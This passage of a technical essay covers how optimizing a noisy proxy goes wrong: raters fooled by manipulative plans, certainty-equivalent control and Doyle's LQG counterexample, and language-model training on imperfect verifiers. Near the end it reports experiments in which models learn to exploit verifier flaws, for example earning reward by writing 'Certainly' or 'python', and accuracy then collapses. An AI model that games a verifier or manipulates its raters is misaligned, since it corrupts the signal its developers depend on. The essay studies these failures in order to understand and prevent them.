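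They also simulated best-of-N with up to 512 candidates, whose true values were spread evenly between about −1.73 and 1.73. In all six settings where the errors were larger for better candidates, 512 candidates gave the best result. In four of the six settings where the errors were larger for worse candidates, the average value of the chosen candidate rose and then fell by a statistically reliable amount as N grew. The largest fall was 1.94. Since no candidate was worth more than 1.73, that fall took the average below zero, which is what a random choice would give.

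In one of the failing settings, the score still had a rank accuracy of 0.828. Rank accuracy is a common way to judge a reward model, but it would not have revealed this failure, because it measures how well a score orders ordinary candidates, most of which never rank near the top in a long search.

### Dependence without a change in spread

Errors can also depend on true value by moving up or down with it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the assumption of independence and, in its light-tailed scenario, lets value and error be jointly normal with any covariance. If V has variance τ² and its covariance with X is c, each extra point of score changes the expected true value by

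(τ² + c)/Var(U).

Selecting for a high score therefore lowers true value when c is below −τ².

This problem differs from the erratic rater's. The average rating changes by 1 + c/τ² for each extra point of quality, so when c is below −τ², raters give better plans lower ratings on average. Anyone who compared their ratings with the plans' later results would notice. If the raters are unbiased given the truth, c is 0, and jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent. A jointly normal model therefore cannot represent raters who are unbiased but more erratic about some plans than others. In the example at the start of this section, quality and error also have zero covariance, so a check for correlation between them would find none.

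### Whether persuasive plans produce noise

All of this matters only if real errors depend on quality. The reviewer who rejected independent noise as a model of manipulative plans gave another example in the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. A smile on a human-looking face is ordinarily a sign of a happy person, but it would not be in a world with many more lifeless copies of people than real people.

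Another reader objected to writing the rating as quality plus error at all. Any two unrelated functions can be written this way, by calling one the rating and the other the quality and defining the error as the difference between them. That error depends on quality by construction, and it will usually be large wherever the rating is highest.

One of the essay's authors defended independence as a reasonable toy model. Some features of a plan improve both the plan and its rating, such as a real solution to a known safety problem. Others improve only the rating, such as sophisticated vocabulary, an optimistic tone, or a trick that gets the rater to type a very large number. The author expected the second kind to have little effect on quality either way.

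This is plausible if good and bad plans are equally likely to contain such tricks. It is less plausible if the plans' writer wants high ratings, because only bad plans need tricks to get them. Kwa and colleagues later conceded that independence "seems to be violated in practice", and that the obvious ways to relax it make their theorems false. They suspect dependence explains why optimizing a reward model can lower true value even when the model's scores look light-tailed.

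Raters can be unbiased at every level of quality even if some plans manipulate them. Suppose quality is standard normal and, at each level of quality below −1, one plan in 1,000 manipulates the raters into adding 10 points. The raters mark the other plans below −1 down by 0.01 and rate everything else exactly right. Their errors then average zero at every level of quality, and the standard deviation is only about 0.3 even among the bad plans. A search through 1,000 plans has about a 15% chance of including a manipulative one, but a search through 100,000 will include about 16, and one of them will almost certainly have the highest rating.

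A reader objected to the essay's use of the word "catastrophic", pointing out that a search that does no better than chance only leaves people where they started. An author replied that the term was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses one skill while learning another, and that they had found no simple assumption about dependence that would produce worse outcomes. However, the simple assumption that errors are normally distributed and larger for worse plans does produce worse outcomes.

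### When dependence helps

Dependence between error and quality helps when the errors are largest for good plans. If the erratic interval in the first example is moved to plans of quality between 1 and 2, plans rated above 4 have an average quality of about 1.46 instead of −0.97. This average approaches 2 as the threshold rises, even though the raters still overrate almost every plan they choose.

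Dependence may also help when good plans are easier to check, as with Thomas and Kwa's example of formal proofs. A proof checker helps because bad plans fail the check. Accuracy about good plans is not enough, since the raters in the first example judge every good plan perfectly. If a check removed 99% of the plans with quality between −2 and −1, the remaining plans rated above 4 would have an average quality of about 3.5. This protection also has a limit, since the average would fall to about 0.1 for plans rated above 5 and about −1.2 for plans rated above 6.

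A second rating can help more if the errors are independent from one rating to the next. New raters would then give the plans that first scored above 4 an average of about −0.97, which would expose the problem immediately. Errors caused by persuasion are more likely to repeat across raters, because a plan that fools one rater will probably fool the next.

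## Feedback controllers designed from an estimated model

A feedback controller steers a machine, such as a drone, by repeatedly measuring and acting. Gusts and sensors add fresh noise each time, while errors in the engineers' model of the machine stay fixed. If the model is right, the controller can treat its noisy estimates as exact, and no other controller would do better. The same controller may be almost perfect or may make the machine unstable if the model is slightly wrong.

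### Why gusts do not change the best rule

Take a drone that should hover at a fixed height. Let x be its height above the target in decimetres, u the movement that the controller commands for the next second, and w the push from a gust. One second later the height is

x′ = x + u + w.

The gusts are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The cost each second is x² + 2u², which penalizes both missing the target and using the motors, and the controller should keep the long-run average cost low. Engineers call x the state and u the control input. In larger problems, x and u are lists of numbers, x′ = Ax + Bu + w for some matrices A and B, and the cost is still quadratic.

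Suppose the sensor is perfect, and that the total future cost from height x is Px² plus a constant. The controller should then choose u to minimize

2u² + E[P(x + u + w)²] = 2u² + P(x + u)² + 2P(x + u)·E[w] + P·E[w²].

The third term is zero because the gusts average zero, and the fourth doesn't contain u. The best u is therefore the same as in still air, −xP/(2 + P). Substituting it back gives P = 1 + 2P/(2 + P), so P is 2 and u is −x/2, which means the controller should correct half the deviation every second. The average cost is P·E[w²], or 2. Gusts twice as strong would raise it to 8 without changing the rule.

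This property is called certainty equivalence. Hansen and Sargent's *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* (2004) traces it to Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957. QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* describes it as finding the best decisions as if the future were known, then replacing the unknown future values with their best forecasts.

The recipe depends on the quadratic cost. If hitting the ground were much worse than flying too high, the controller should aim above the target, and higher still in stronger gusts. Economists use the quadratic case as a benchmark for the same reason. Hansen and Sargent note that households save more as a precaution when their preferences differ from the quadratic case in a particular way.

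### The Kalman filter as repeated shrinkage

Now give the drone a noisy height sensor, whose readings y equal x plus an independent normal error with variance 2, and let the gusts be normal too. Before each reading, the controller can predict the height from its last estimate and its last command. Let M be the variance of the prediction's error. The best estimate after the reading is

prediction + α(y − prediction), with α = M/(M + 2).

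This is the shrinkage formula from the investment projects, with the prediction as the prior mean. The remaining error has variance 2M/(M + 2), and the next gust adds 1, so M settles where M = 2M/(M + 2) + 1. This gives M = 2 and α = 1/2. The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, repeats this calculation at every step. If the model is right, each estimate supplies the prior for the next one, whereas a company often has to guess its prior.

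The controller should still correct half the deviation, using the estimate x̂ in place of the height. Given the readings so far, the average of (x + u)² is (x̂ + u)² plus the variance of the estimate's error, which does not depend on u. The average cost is 3, compared with 2 for a perfect sensor and 4 for the same rule applied to the raw readings.

This combination of linear dynamics, quadratic cost and normal noise is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, or LQG. Certainty equivalence can fail outside LQG. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is generally not optimal for nonlinear systems, but bounds the loss when the costs and dynamics are smooth.

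The loss can also keep growing if actions affect what the sensor picks up. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies a sensor whose reading is proportional to the input times the state, plus noise. When the estimated state is near zero, certainty equivalence chooses a small input, so the reading is uninformative. For some of these systems, compared with a controller that ignores its readings, one that occasionally uses a larger input just to get a clear reading reduces the loss by an amount that grows in proportion to the running time. Certainty equivalence reduces it by only a bounded amount.

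### Doyle's counterexample

So far we have assumed that the model is exactly right. Engineers in the 1970s knew that, with exact measurements of the whole state, the optimal rule keeps the system stable as long as the input acts with at least half the assumed strength. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no such guarantee remains once the controller relies on a Kalman filter.

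His example has two state variables, which change at the rates

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w,

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w.

The sensor measures only x₁, with noise of intensity 1. The disturbance w has intensity σ, and the cost rate is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Without control, deviations grow exponentially. The design assumes that m, the strength of the input, is 1. The optimal rule is then u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), and the filter corrects both estimates at d times the gap between the reading and x̂₁, where

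f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Doyle showed that the controlled system can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0.

If q and σ are both 60, both gains are 10. The first condition becomes m < 1.01 and the second m > 0.92. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the full stability test for this system raises the lower limit to 0.93. With m at 1.02, a small deviation doubles about every 16 units of time. Under the model, this controller has a finite average cost, but its true average cost is infinite. With exact measurements of both variables, the same rule would keep the system stable for any m above 0.2.

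The stable range narrows as the gains rise:

| q and σ | Gains f and d | Values of m that keep the system stable |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 4 | 0.92 to 1.06 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.91 to 1.03 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.93 to 1.01 |
| 9,600 | 100 | 0.990 to 1.0001 |

A larger q makes accuracy more important relative to effort, and a larger σ makes the filter respond more strongly to its latest readings. Both changes make the controller react more strongly. If m is 1.02, the filter's predictions miss 2% of every input's effect, which appears in the readings as unexplained movement. The filter multiplies that movement by d, the rule multiplies the result by f, and the new input produces more unexplained movement. This is why the stability conditions multiply the mismatch 1 − m by df. Doyle pointed out that engineers had often increased q and σ in the hope of making controllers less sensitive to errors.

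In the terms used for pumpkins and plans, the options are controllers, V is minus a controller's true average cost, and U is minus the cost the model predicts. The error is fixed, because the same wrong m enters every prediction. It is small for gentle controllers and infinite for some forceful ones, so this is an extremal failure. An unbiased estimate of m does not prevent this failure. If m is equally likely to be 0.98 or 1.02, its mean is the assumed value of 1, but the controller with gains of 10 has a 50% chance of being unstable, so its expected cost is infinite.

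### When small model errors hardly matter

*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) gives a much more encouraging result for an engineer who estimates the model from data and then designs the controller as if the estimate were exact. If the error in each matrix is at most ε, and ε is small enough, the average cost exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times ε². This holds whether the state is measured exactly or estimated with a Kalman filter.

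The drone with a perfect sensor shows why. If the controller corrects a fraction K of the deviation each second, its average cost exceeds the minimum by

4 · (K − ½)² · Var(x).

An error of size ε in the model shifts K by an amount roughly proportional to ε, so the square of that shift is roughly proportional to ε². Suppose the engineer overestimates the strength of the motors by 10%. The controller then corrects 48.4% of the deviation instead of 50%, and the average cost rises by 0.07%. If the overestimate is 20%, the cost rises by 0.28%, about four times as much.

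Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) gave the earlier guarantee in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*. They estimated both the model and the size of its possible error, then designed a controller to perform well for every model within that error. Their bound on the loss is proportional to ε. Since ε usually shrinks as 1/√N with N observations, the bound for certainty equivalence shrinks as 1/N and the bound for the robust design as 1/√N.

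But certainty equivalence tolerates much less model uncertainty than the robust design does. In Dean and colleagues' simulations, controllers designed without accounting for this uncertainty were often unstable even with abundant data, while the robust design produced a stable controller from few observations. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness is useful when uncertainty is moderate, and that certainty equivalence does better when it is small.

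This is compatible with Doyle's result. For any one system and cost, certainty equivalence works well below some ε, but no single ε works for all of them. In Doyle's example, the controller with gains of 10 tolerates an input 1% stronger than assumed, and the one with gains of 100 tolerates only 0.01%. Mania and colleagues say that their guarantee depends on how much mismatch each system can tolerate.

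### Data that cannot reveal the error

A controller cannot always correct its own model as it runs, because its own behaviour limits what can be learned from the data. If a drone always corrects half its deviation, its deviations will halve each second, apart from gusts, as the correct model predicts. They would also halve if the motors were 20% stronger and deviations grew by 10% a second on their own, since 1.1 − 0.5 × 1.2 is also 0.5. The best correction for that drone would be 54%, but no amount of data gathered under the 50% rule could distinguish the two cases.

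Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, work out when this matters. If the controller is not penalized for using the motors, the best correction depends only on the ratio between the drone's own growth rate and the strength of its motors, and errors that cannot be detected from the data leave that ratio unchanged. More generally, if no undetectable error changes the best controller, a certainty-equivalent controller that keeps re-estimating its model has a total loss of order log² T above that of the best controller over T steps. They also prove that around a system where this condition fails, no method can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than √T. One remedy is to add small random inputs, which make the data more informative. Mania and colleagues show that certainty equivalence then achieves a loss of about √T if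 the random inputs shrink at the right rate.

Rare failures need separate protection because a single bad estimate can destabilize the system. The algorithm from Vignola and colleagues starts with a controller already known to be stable and adds random inputs for a short period before relying on its estimates. If the state later grows too large, it permanently returns to the original controller. They choose the settings so that the chance of failure is about 1/T², because a fixed chance, however small, would add a loss proportional to T.

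### If every error is at most ε

A simple bound covers greedy choice among any options, whether controllers, plans or pumpkins. Suppose the error on every option is at most ε in size. Let c be the option with the highest signal and b the one with the highest true value. Then

V_c ≥ U_c − ε ≥ U_b − ε ≥ V_b − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the bound on the errors, and the middle step holds because c has the highest signal. Greedy choice therefore loses at most 2ε. For example, if a scale is never wrong by more than half a kilogram, the pumpkin with the highest reading weighs at most 1 kg less than the heaviest one.

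The proof does not require the errors to average zero or to be independent of true value. It holds for any number of options, even if an adversary chooses the errors after seeing every option. The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. If the best pumpkin weighs 10 kg and reads 9.5, one that weighs just over 9 kg can read slightly more than 9.5 and win.

It is hard to establish that the error is below ε for every option a search could reach, but the bound requires this because the search may find any exceptions. In Doyle's example, no ε holds for every controller, because the model predicts a finite cost for some whose true cost is infinite. Dean and colleagues' proof follows the same steps as the 2ε bound, but with ratios of costs instead of differences. The possible ratio is larger for some controllers than for others, so their design also penalizes controllers that are sensitive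 to errors in the model.

The loss can be much smaller than 2ε if similar options have similar errors, since shared errors do not affect the choice. Suppose true value falls by h/2 times the squared distance from the best option, and the error changes at a constant rate s along that distance. The signal then peaks at a distance s/h from the best option, and the loss is s²/(2h). In the linear-quadratic problem, s is proportional to ε when the model error is small, so the loss is proportional to ε², as in Mania and colleagues' result.

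### Designing for the worst case

LQG control minimizes average cost under random noise, while H-infinity control minimizes the cost of the worst disturbance whose average power is limited (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*). For the drone with a perfect sensor and any rule that corrects between half and all of the deviation, the worst disturbance is a steady wind. The table compares random gusts with a steady wind of the same average power.

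| Share of deviation corrected each second | Average cost in random gusts | Average cost in a steady wind |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 60% | 2.05 | 4.78 |
| 80% | 2.38 | 3.56 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

H-infinity design selects the last row, which halves the worst-case cost compared with the first row but raises the cost in ordinary gusts by 50%. The 60% rule is a better tradeoff, since it raises the cost in gusts by about 2% and lowers it in a steady wind by 20%.

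Engineers can reach such compromises by subtracting a penalty of γ² per unit of disturbance power from the adversary's objective. Setting γ² to 8 leads to a rule close to 60%, and the rule approaches 100% as γ² falls to 3. Below 3, the adversary can raise the cost minus the penalty without limit, whatever the controller does. Lee and colleagues proved that with exact measurements, the extra cost in ordinary conditions shrinks as 1/γ⁴ when γ is large, so a little robustness adds little cost. They also found that robustness adds little cost if the controller can easily move every part of the state, and more if disturbances strongly affect the controlled system.

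Hansen and Sargent consider a decision maker who distrusts the model's probabilities. An imagined adversary may replace the model's distribution p₀ with any other distribution p, but pays θ for each nat of KL divergence between them. To find the worst case, let p\* be p₀ reweighted by exp(cost/θ). Expanding the logarithms gives, for every p,

E_p[cost] − θ·KL(p ‖ p₀) = θ log E₀[exp(cost/θ)] − θ·KL(p ‖ p\*),

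where E₀ is the average under p₀. The last term is smallest when p equals p\*, so the worst case is worth

θ log E₀[exp(cost/θ)].

This is the KL-penalized objective used to train language models, except that the adversary maximizes a cost instead of a score. If the cost is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the formula gives μ + s²/(2θ). For example, if θ is 10, a project with an expected cost of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 is treated as costing 105.

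For linear-quadratic problems, this leads to the same kind of rule as H-infinity. Shifting the mean of a normal gust with variance 1 by δ uses δ²/2 nats, so a penalty of θ per nat equals a penalty of θ/2 per unit of power. A form of certainty equivalence also holds. Hansen and Sargent show that the first step of the recipe is unchanged, but the second uses forecasts from the adversary's distribution. Unlike the ordinary rule, the robust one depends on how strong the gusts are, because a larger push by the adversary is harder to detect in noisier weather.

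The formula can also give an infinite worst case. The drone's costs are squares of normal quantities, so they have exponential tails, and the worst case is finite only if θ is above 6, or equivalently if γ² is above 3. If costs are heavy-tailed, E₀[exp(cost/θ)] is infinite for every θ, and the KL penalty restrains the adversary no better than it restrains a policy trained on heavy-tailed scores. Every option with heavy-tailed costs then has an infinite worst case, so the criterion cannot rank them.

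A design protects only against the errors its designer had in mind. The H-infinity rule for the drone does better than the ordinary rule in a steady wind, but it becomes unstable if the motors are more than twice as strong as assumed, while the ordinary rule remains stable up to four times the assumed strength. Choosing options by the low end of their plausible values, as developers sometimes do with reward models, has the same limitation, because the true value may lie outside the range they considered plausible.

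Doyle suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise that the real system does not have. In his example, assuming more of the disturbance that hits both variables makes the controller more fragile, but assuming a lot of noise that enters only where the input does makes it less fragile, because the filter treats an input of the wrong strength as a disturbance at that point. As this second kind of fictitious noise grows, the range of safe input strengths approaches the range for exact measurements, but the filter also passes more of the real sensor noise on to the controls.

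## Training language models on verifiers that make mistakes

Like the drone's controller, a language model in training repeatedly acts on noisy measurements. Developers give it a problem with a checkable result, let it write several answers, and have a program called a verifier mark each one right or wrong. Training then makes the accepted answers more likely. Verifiers sometimes reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key says 1/3. A verifier that checks code by running tests can also accept a program that passes them all but is still wrong.

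Some studies conclude that a verifier's mistakes hardly matter, and others that they ruin training. Two factors explain most of the disagreement. The first is whether the mistakes vary randomly from one check to the next or repeat consistently, and the second is whether the model can learn to produce the outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts.

Developers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe that paired each problem with a program that passed or failed the model's answer. For school mathematics, the program took the last number in the model's output and compared it with the answer key. Verifiers for code usually run the model's program on a set of tests.

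### How GRPO learns from right and wrong answers

The usual training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and each answer gets a reward r of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. GRPO then computes each answer's advantage:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the rejected answers have an advantage of −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

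Let V be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let U be the verifier's verdict. Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a (the false-positive rate) and rejects a right one with probability b (the false-negative rate), whatever else the answer contains. Then

E[U | V] = a(1 − V) + (1 − b)V = a + (1 − a − b)V.

Right answers receive more reward than wrong ones on average when the factor J = 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index, is positive. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, wrong answers receive 0.1 on average and right ones 0.8, so J is 0.7. If J is zero, the verdicts contain no information about correctness, and if J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average.

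These verdicts are biased given the truth, since wrong answers average 0.1 instead of 0. But (U − a)/J is unbiased, and GRPO computes the same advantages from it as from U, because subtracting the group average removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. For GRPO, any verifier with fresh noise and a positive J is therefore as good as an unbiased one with the same noise.

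### Why fresh noise slows learning but does not redirect it

In a simpler form of training, the model learns in each round to imitate exactly the answers that the verifier accepted. If the model starts by answering a quarter of the problems correctly, the odds of a right answer are 1 to 3. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so a right answer is eight times as likely to pass. After one round the odds are 8 to 3, which is an accuracy of 73%. If the verifier's mistakes are random and independent each time it checks an answer, each further round also multiplies the odds by eight, and accuracy rises to 96% after the second round and 99% after the third.

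Now suppose a verifier has the same error rates but always makes the same mistakes. After the first round, the model writes only answers that this verifier accepts, including some wrong ones. The second round removes nothing, and accuracy stays at 73%.

GRPO takes small steps instead of whole rounds, but the logic is similar. If p is the model's accuracy, its average reward is a + Jp. Because a does not depend on the model, the change that raises p fastest also raises the average reward fastest, though the reward rises only J times as fast as p. Each update therefore combines a useful step, scaled by J, with a random step that averages zero. Over T updates of size η, the useful steps add up in proportion to ηT, and the random ones only in proportion to η√T. Halving the step size and doubling the number of updates keeps the progress and reduces the accumulated noise by about 30%. This is the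 idea behind stochastic approximation, which Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced in 1951. Under suitable conditions, it converges to the same place as it would without noise if the step sizes shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite.

The delay can still be long. For a single problem that the model solves 25% of the time, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, training needs about 2.2 times as many answers to estimate the useful direction as precisely as it would with a perfect verifier. If the verifier reverses 40% of its verdicts at random, J is 0.2 and training needs 25 times as many.

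Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Rate or Fate?* that, under GRPO, the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. In the 25% example, the gap is 1.57 with the noisy verifier and 2.31 with a perfect one, so learning starts about two thirds as fast. In their model, noise that leaves J positive slows learning, but the share of wrong answers still falls to zero. That share stays constant if J is zero and rises to one if J is negative.

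False negatives slow training most in its last stage. When a perfect verifier accepts nearly everything, σ is small, so dividing by it magnifies the few remaining differences in reward. A verifier that randomly rejects right answers keeps σ large even when the model makes no mistakes. According to Rad and colleagues, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks as 1/t² over training time t with a perfect verifier, but only as 1/t with any false negatives.

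Fresh noise does change which policy is optimal if developers also use a KL penalty. Maximizing a + Jp − β·KL is the same as maximizing p − (β/J)·KL, so the noise effectively strengthens the penalty. If the model initially solves a problem 25% of the time, training with β = 0.5 raises this to 71% with a perfect verifier and 57% with J = 0.7. With β = 0.1, both exceed 99%. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that GRPO with a fixed KL penalty also settles at a lower accuracy when the verdicts are noisy, however long training lasts.

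### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know the verifier's false positive rate a and false negative rate b, they can replace each verdict U (1 for accept, 0 for reject) with (U − a)/J, where J = 1 − a − b. Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14, so the average reward is exactly 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

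The correction alone has no effect on GRPO, which cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either skip the division by the standard deviation or divide by an estimate of the noise-free standard deviation. Without the division, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, or 1.43 here, because subtracting the group average still removes the shift. A higher learning rate and a weaker KL penalty would do the same. The correction restores the size of the average step, but it also magnifies the random steps.

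They tested these error rates on grade-school mathematics. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, reached 74.3% with perfect verdicts, 69.4% with noisy ones and 71.2% with the correction. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 65.7% with perfect verdicts to 59.8% with noisy ones, but the correction raised it to 71.0%. Removing a bias can't explain why the corrected run beat the one with perfect verdicts, and El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a form of regularization.

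In practice, someone has to estimate the verifier's error rates. To do this, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the problems and made wrong answers by altering numbers in correct ones. A verifier might catch these artificial mistakes more easily than the ones a model makes itself.

Cai and colleagues also give a forward correction, which needs only b. A simple weighting shows why b can be enough. If accepted answers get a weight of b and rejected ones get b − 1 (0.2 and −0.8 in the example), right answers average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Wrong answers average −J for any a, so the updates push only against wrong answers. To estimate b during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck answers that the rule-based verifier rejected.

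### Experiments with random mistakes

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while randomly reversing some verdicts. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But training stopped after two passes through the problems, before the noisy runs could catch up. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, that models trained with J = 0.3 ended at 16.0 when false negatives were more common and 14.6 when false positives were, compared with 20.8 for models trained on clean verdicts.

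Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they inverted the verdicts on its whole group of answers with some probability. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score late in training was within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0%. At 30% the loss was about 2 points, and at 40% performance dropped substantially. The estimates are rough because there were only 90 test problems and few repeated runs. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

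Inverting all the verdicts in a group is a fairly mild form of noise. At a rate of 10%, nine groups in ten have no false verdicts, and a group whose answers are all right or all wrong still gives the model no training signal. If the verifier instead reverses 10% of individual verdicts, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one false verdict. When all eight answers are right and the verifier rejects one, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.65, larger in magnitude than any in the earlier example. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, 10% noise on individual answers or tests lowered scores by about 3 to 5 points, though they ran most of these settings only once or twice.

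Some models also tolerate more noise than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with the 75.9% it reached without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was 0.4, for which the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

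If noise only slows training, more computing power should make up for it. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested this with two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics. Sampling more answers per problem gave sharply diminishing returns and did not close the gap caused by noise. This is the expected result if the shrunken step is the main problem. A larger group of answers averages out the random part of an update but leaves the useful part at J/σ, so the model needs more or larger updates. The result is evidence against using extra compute for larger groups, but it leaves open whether longer training would have closed the gap.

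The same study found that false negatives hurt more than false positives, while Rad and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. GRPO's division by σ may explain part of this. A verifier with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 has the same J, 0.3, as one with these rates swapped. When the model solves 10% of problems, σ is smaller for the first verifier, so its average steps are 19% larger. When the model solves 90%, the second verifier's steps are 19% larger. False positives therefore slow training more when the model is weak, and false negatives slow it more when the model is strong. Rad and colleagues' model solved few of its problems, whereas even small models solve many grade-school problems.

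### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key produces a fixed error. Each time its question comes up, the verifier rejects the right answer and accepts the same wrong one. Suppose a share w of the keys is wrong, and that a wrong answer matches a wrong key with probability m. Across all questions, a = wm and b = w, so

J = 1 − w(1 + m).

J is 0.4 if half the keys are wrong and m is 0.2, but zero if a verifier reverses half of its verdicts at random. A paper could describe either case as "50% noise", but only the first provides a training signal.

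This J is an average over two kinds of question. It is 1 where the key is right and −m where the key is wrong, so training favours the key's wrong answer whenever the model writes it. A model that solves every problem correctly earns a share 1 − w of the possible reward, while one that memorizes every key earns all of it. The reward is therefore highest for a model that has learned the key's mistakes, whereas this never happens with fresh noise and a positive J.

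A model may take a long time to learn the wrong answers, because memorizing one helps with only one problem, while a method that solves one problem also helps with others. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), half of the answer keys were wrong. Qwen3-4B at first improved about equally on questions with right and wrong keys, and later fell behind on those with wrong keys.

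Yang and colleagues also distinguish wrong keys that the model can produce from those it can't. If the model never writes the key, the verifier rejects every answer and the model learns nothing from the question. Such keys don't mislead the model, but training helped less when there were more of them. Qwen3-4B averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 44.5% after training with 10% of the keys wrong in this way, and 36.1% with 50%. If the model can produce the wrong key, training reinforces the mistake. Yang and colleagues created keys of this second kind by picking from the wrong answers the model had just written, so these keys could change during training.

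Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested answer keys that stayed the same throughout training, using each model's own most frequent wrong answer as the incorrect key. With up to 30% of the keys wrong, most models did about as well as with clean keys, and Qwen models did so on mathematics with up to 70% wrong. Llama models did worse. Their training reward rose about equally fast whatever the share of wrong keys, which suggests that they were memorizing the keys. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, because Qwen had seen much more mathematics and so had more general skill to build on.

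Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined an earlier claim that a model could learn almost as well from answer keys that were all wrong as from correct ones. The wrong keys were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had rejected. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16.4% of these answers were correct, because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or because the checker did not recognize an equivalent form. They removed the correct answers and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9.0 points lower on the MATH-500 benchmark than a model trained on clean keys, and about the same as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

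This kind of wrong key is particularly harmful because it rewards the mistakes the model already tends to make. The model's average reward was 149% higher on the wrong keys than on the clean ones. When the keys were random numbers, the model performed worse after training than before.

Despite the paper's title, the losses at realistic error rates were moderate. Making 10% of the keys wrong lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points over five benchmarks. This is close to what Plesner and colleagues found for random mistakes, so the two papers' results differ little at low rates. Zhu and Kang also studied real annotation errors in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They corrected mistakes in 372 of 600 examples, and training on the corrected versions raised accuracy by 5 to 12% across five models.

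The correction for random noise did not help with wrong keys. On a question with a wrong key, the update points in the wrong direction, and dividing by the average J only makes it larger. Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction and several other improvements to GRPO did no better than plain GRPO when half of the keys were wrong. Correcting the keys works better. Yang and colleagues replace a key when the model's most common answer stays the same and becomes more frequent over training. Their method raised average scores by nearly 4 points, but it relies on the model learning general skills before it memorizes the mistakes.

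### Mistakes the model can learn to trigger

A wrong answer in the key affects one question, but a verifier may also make the same mistake on every question. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such mistakes into a verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They took two models that solved about a fifth of the problems and trained them for 500 steps. The table gives the models' accuracy on new problems after training.

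| The verifier's mistake | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
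| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

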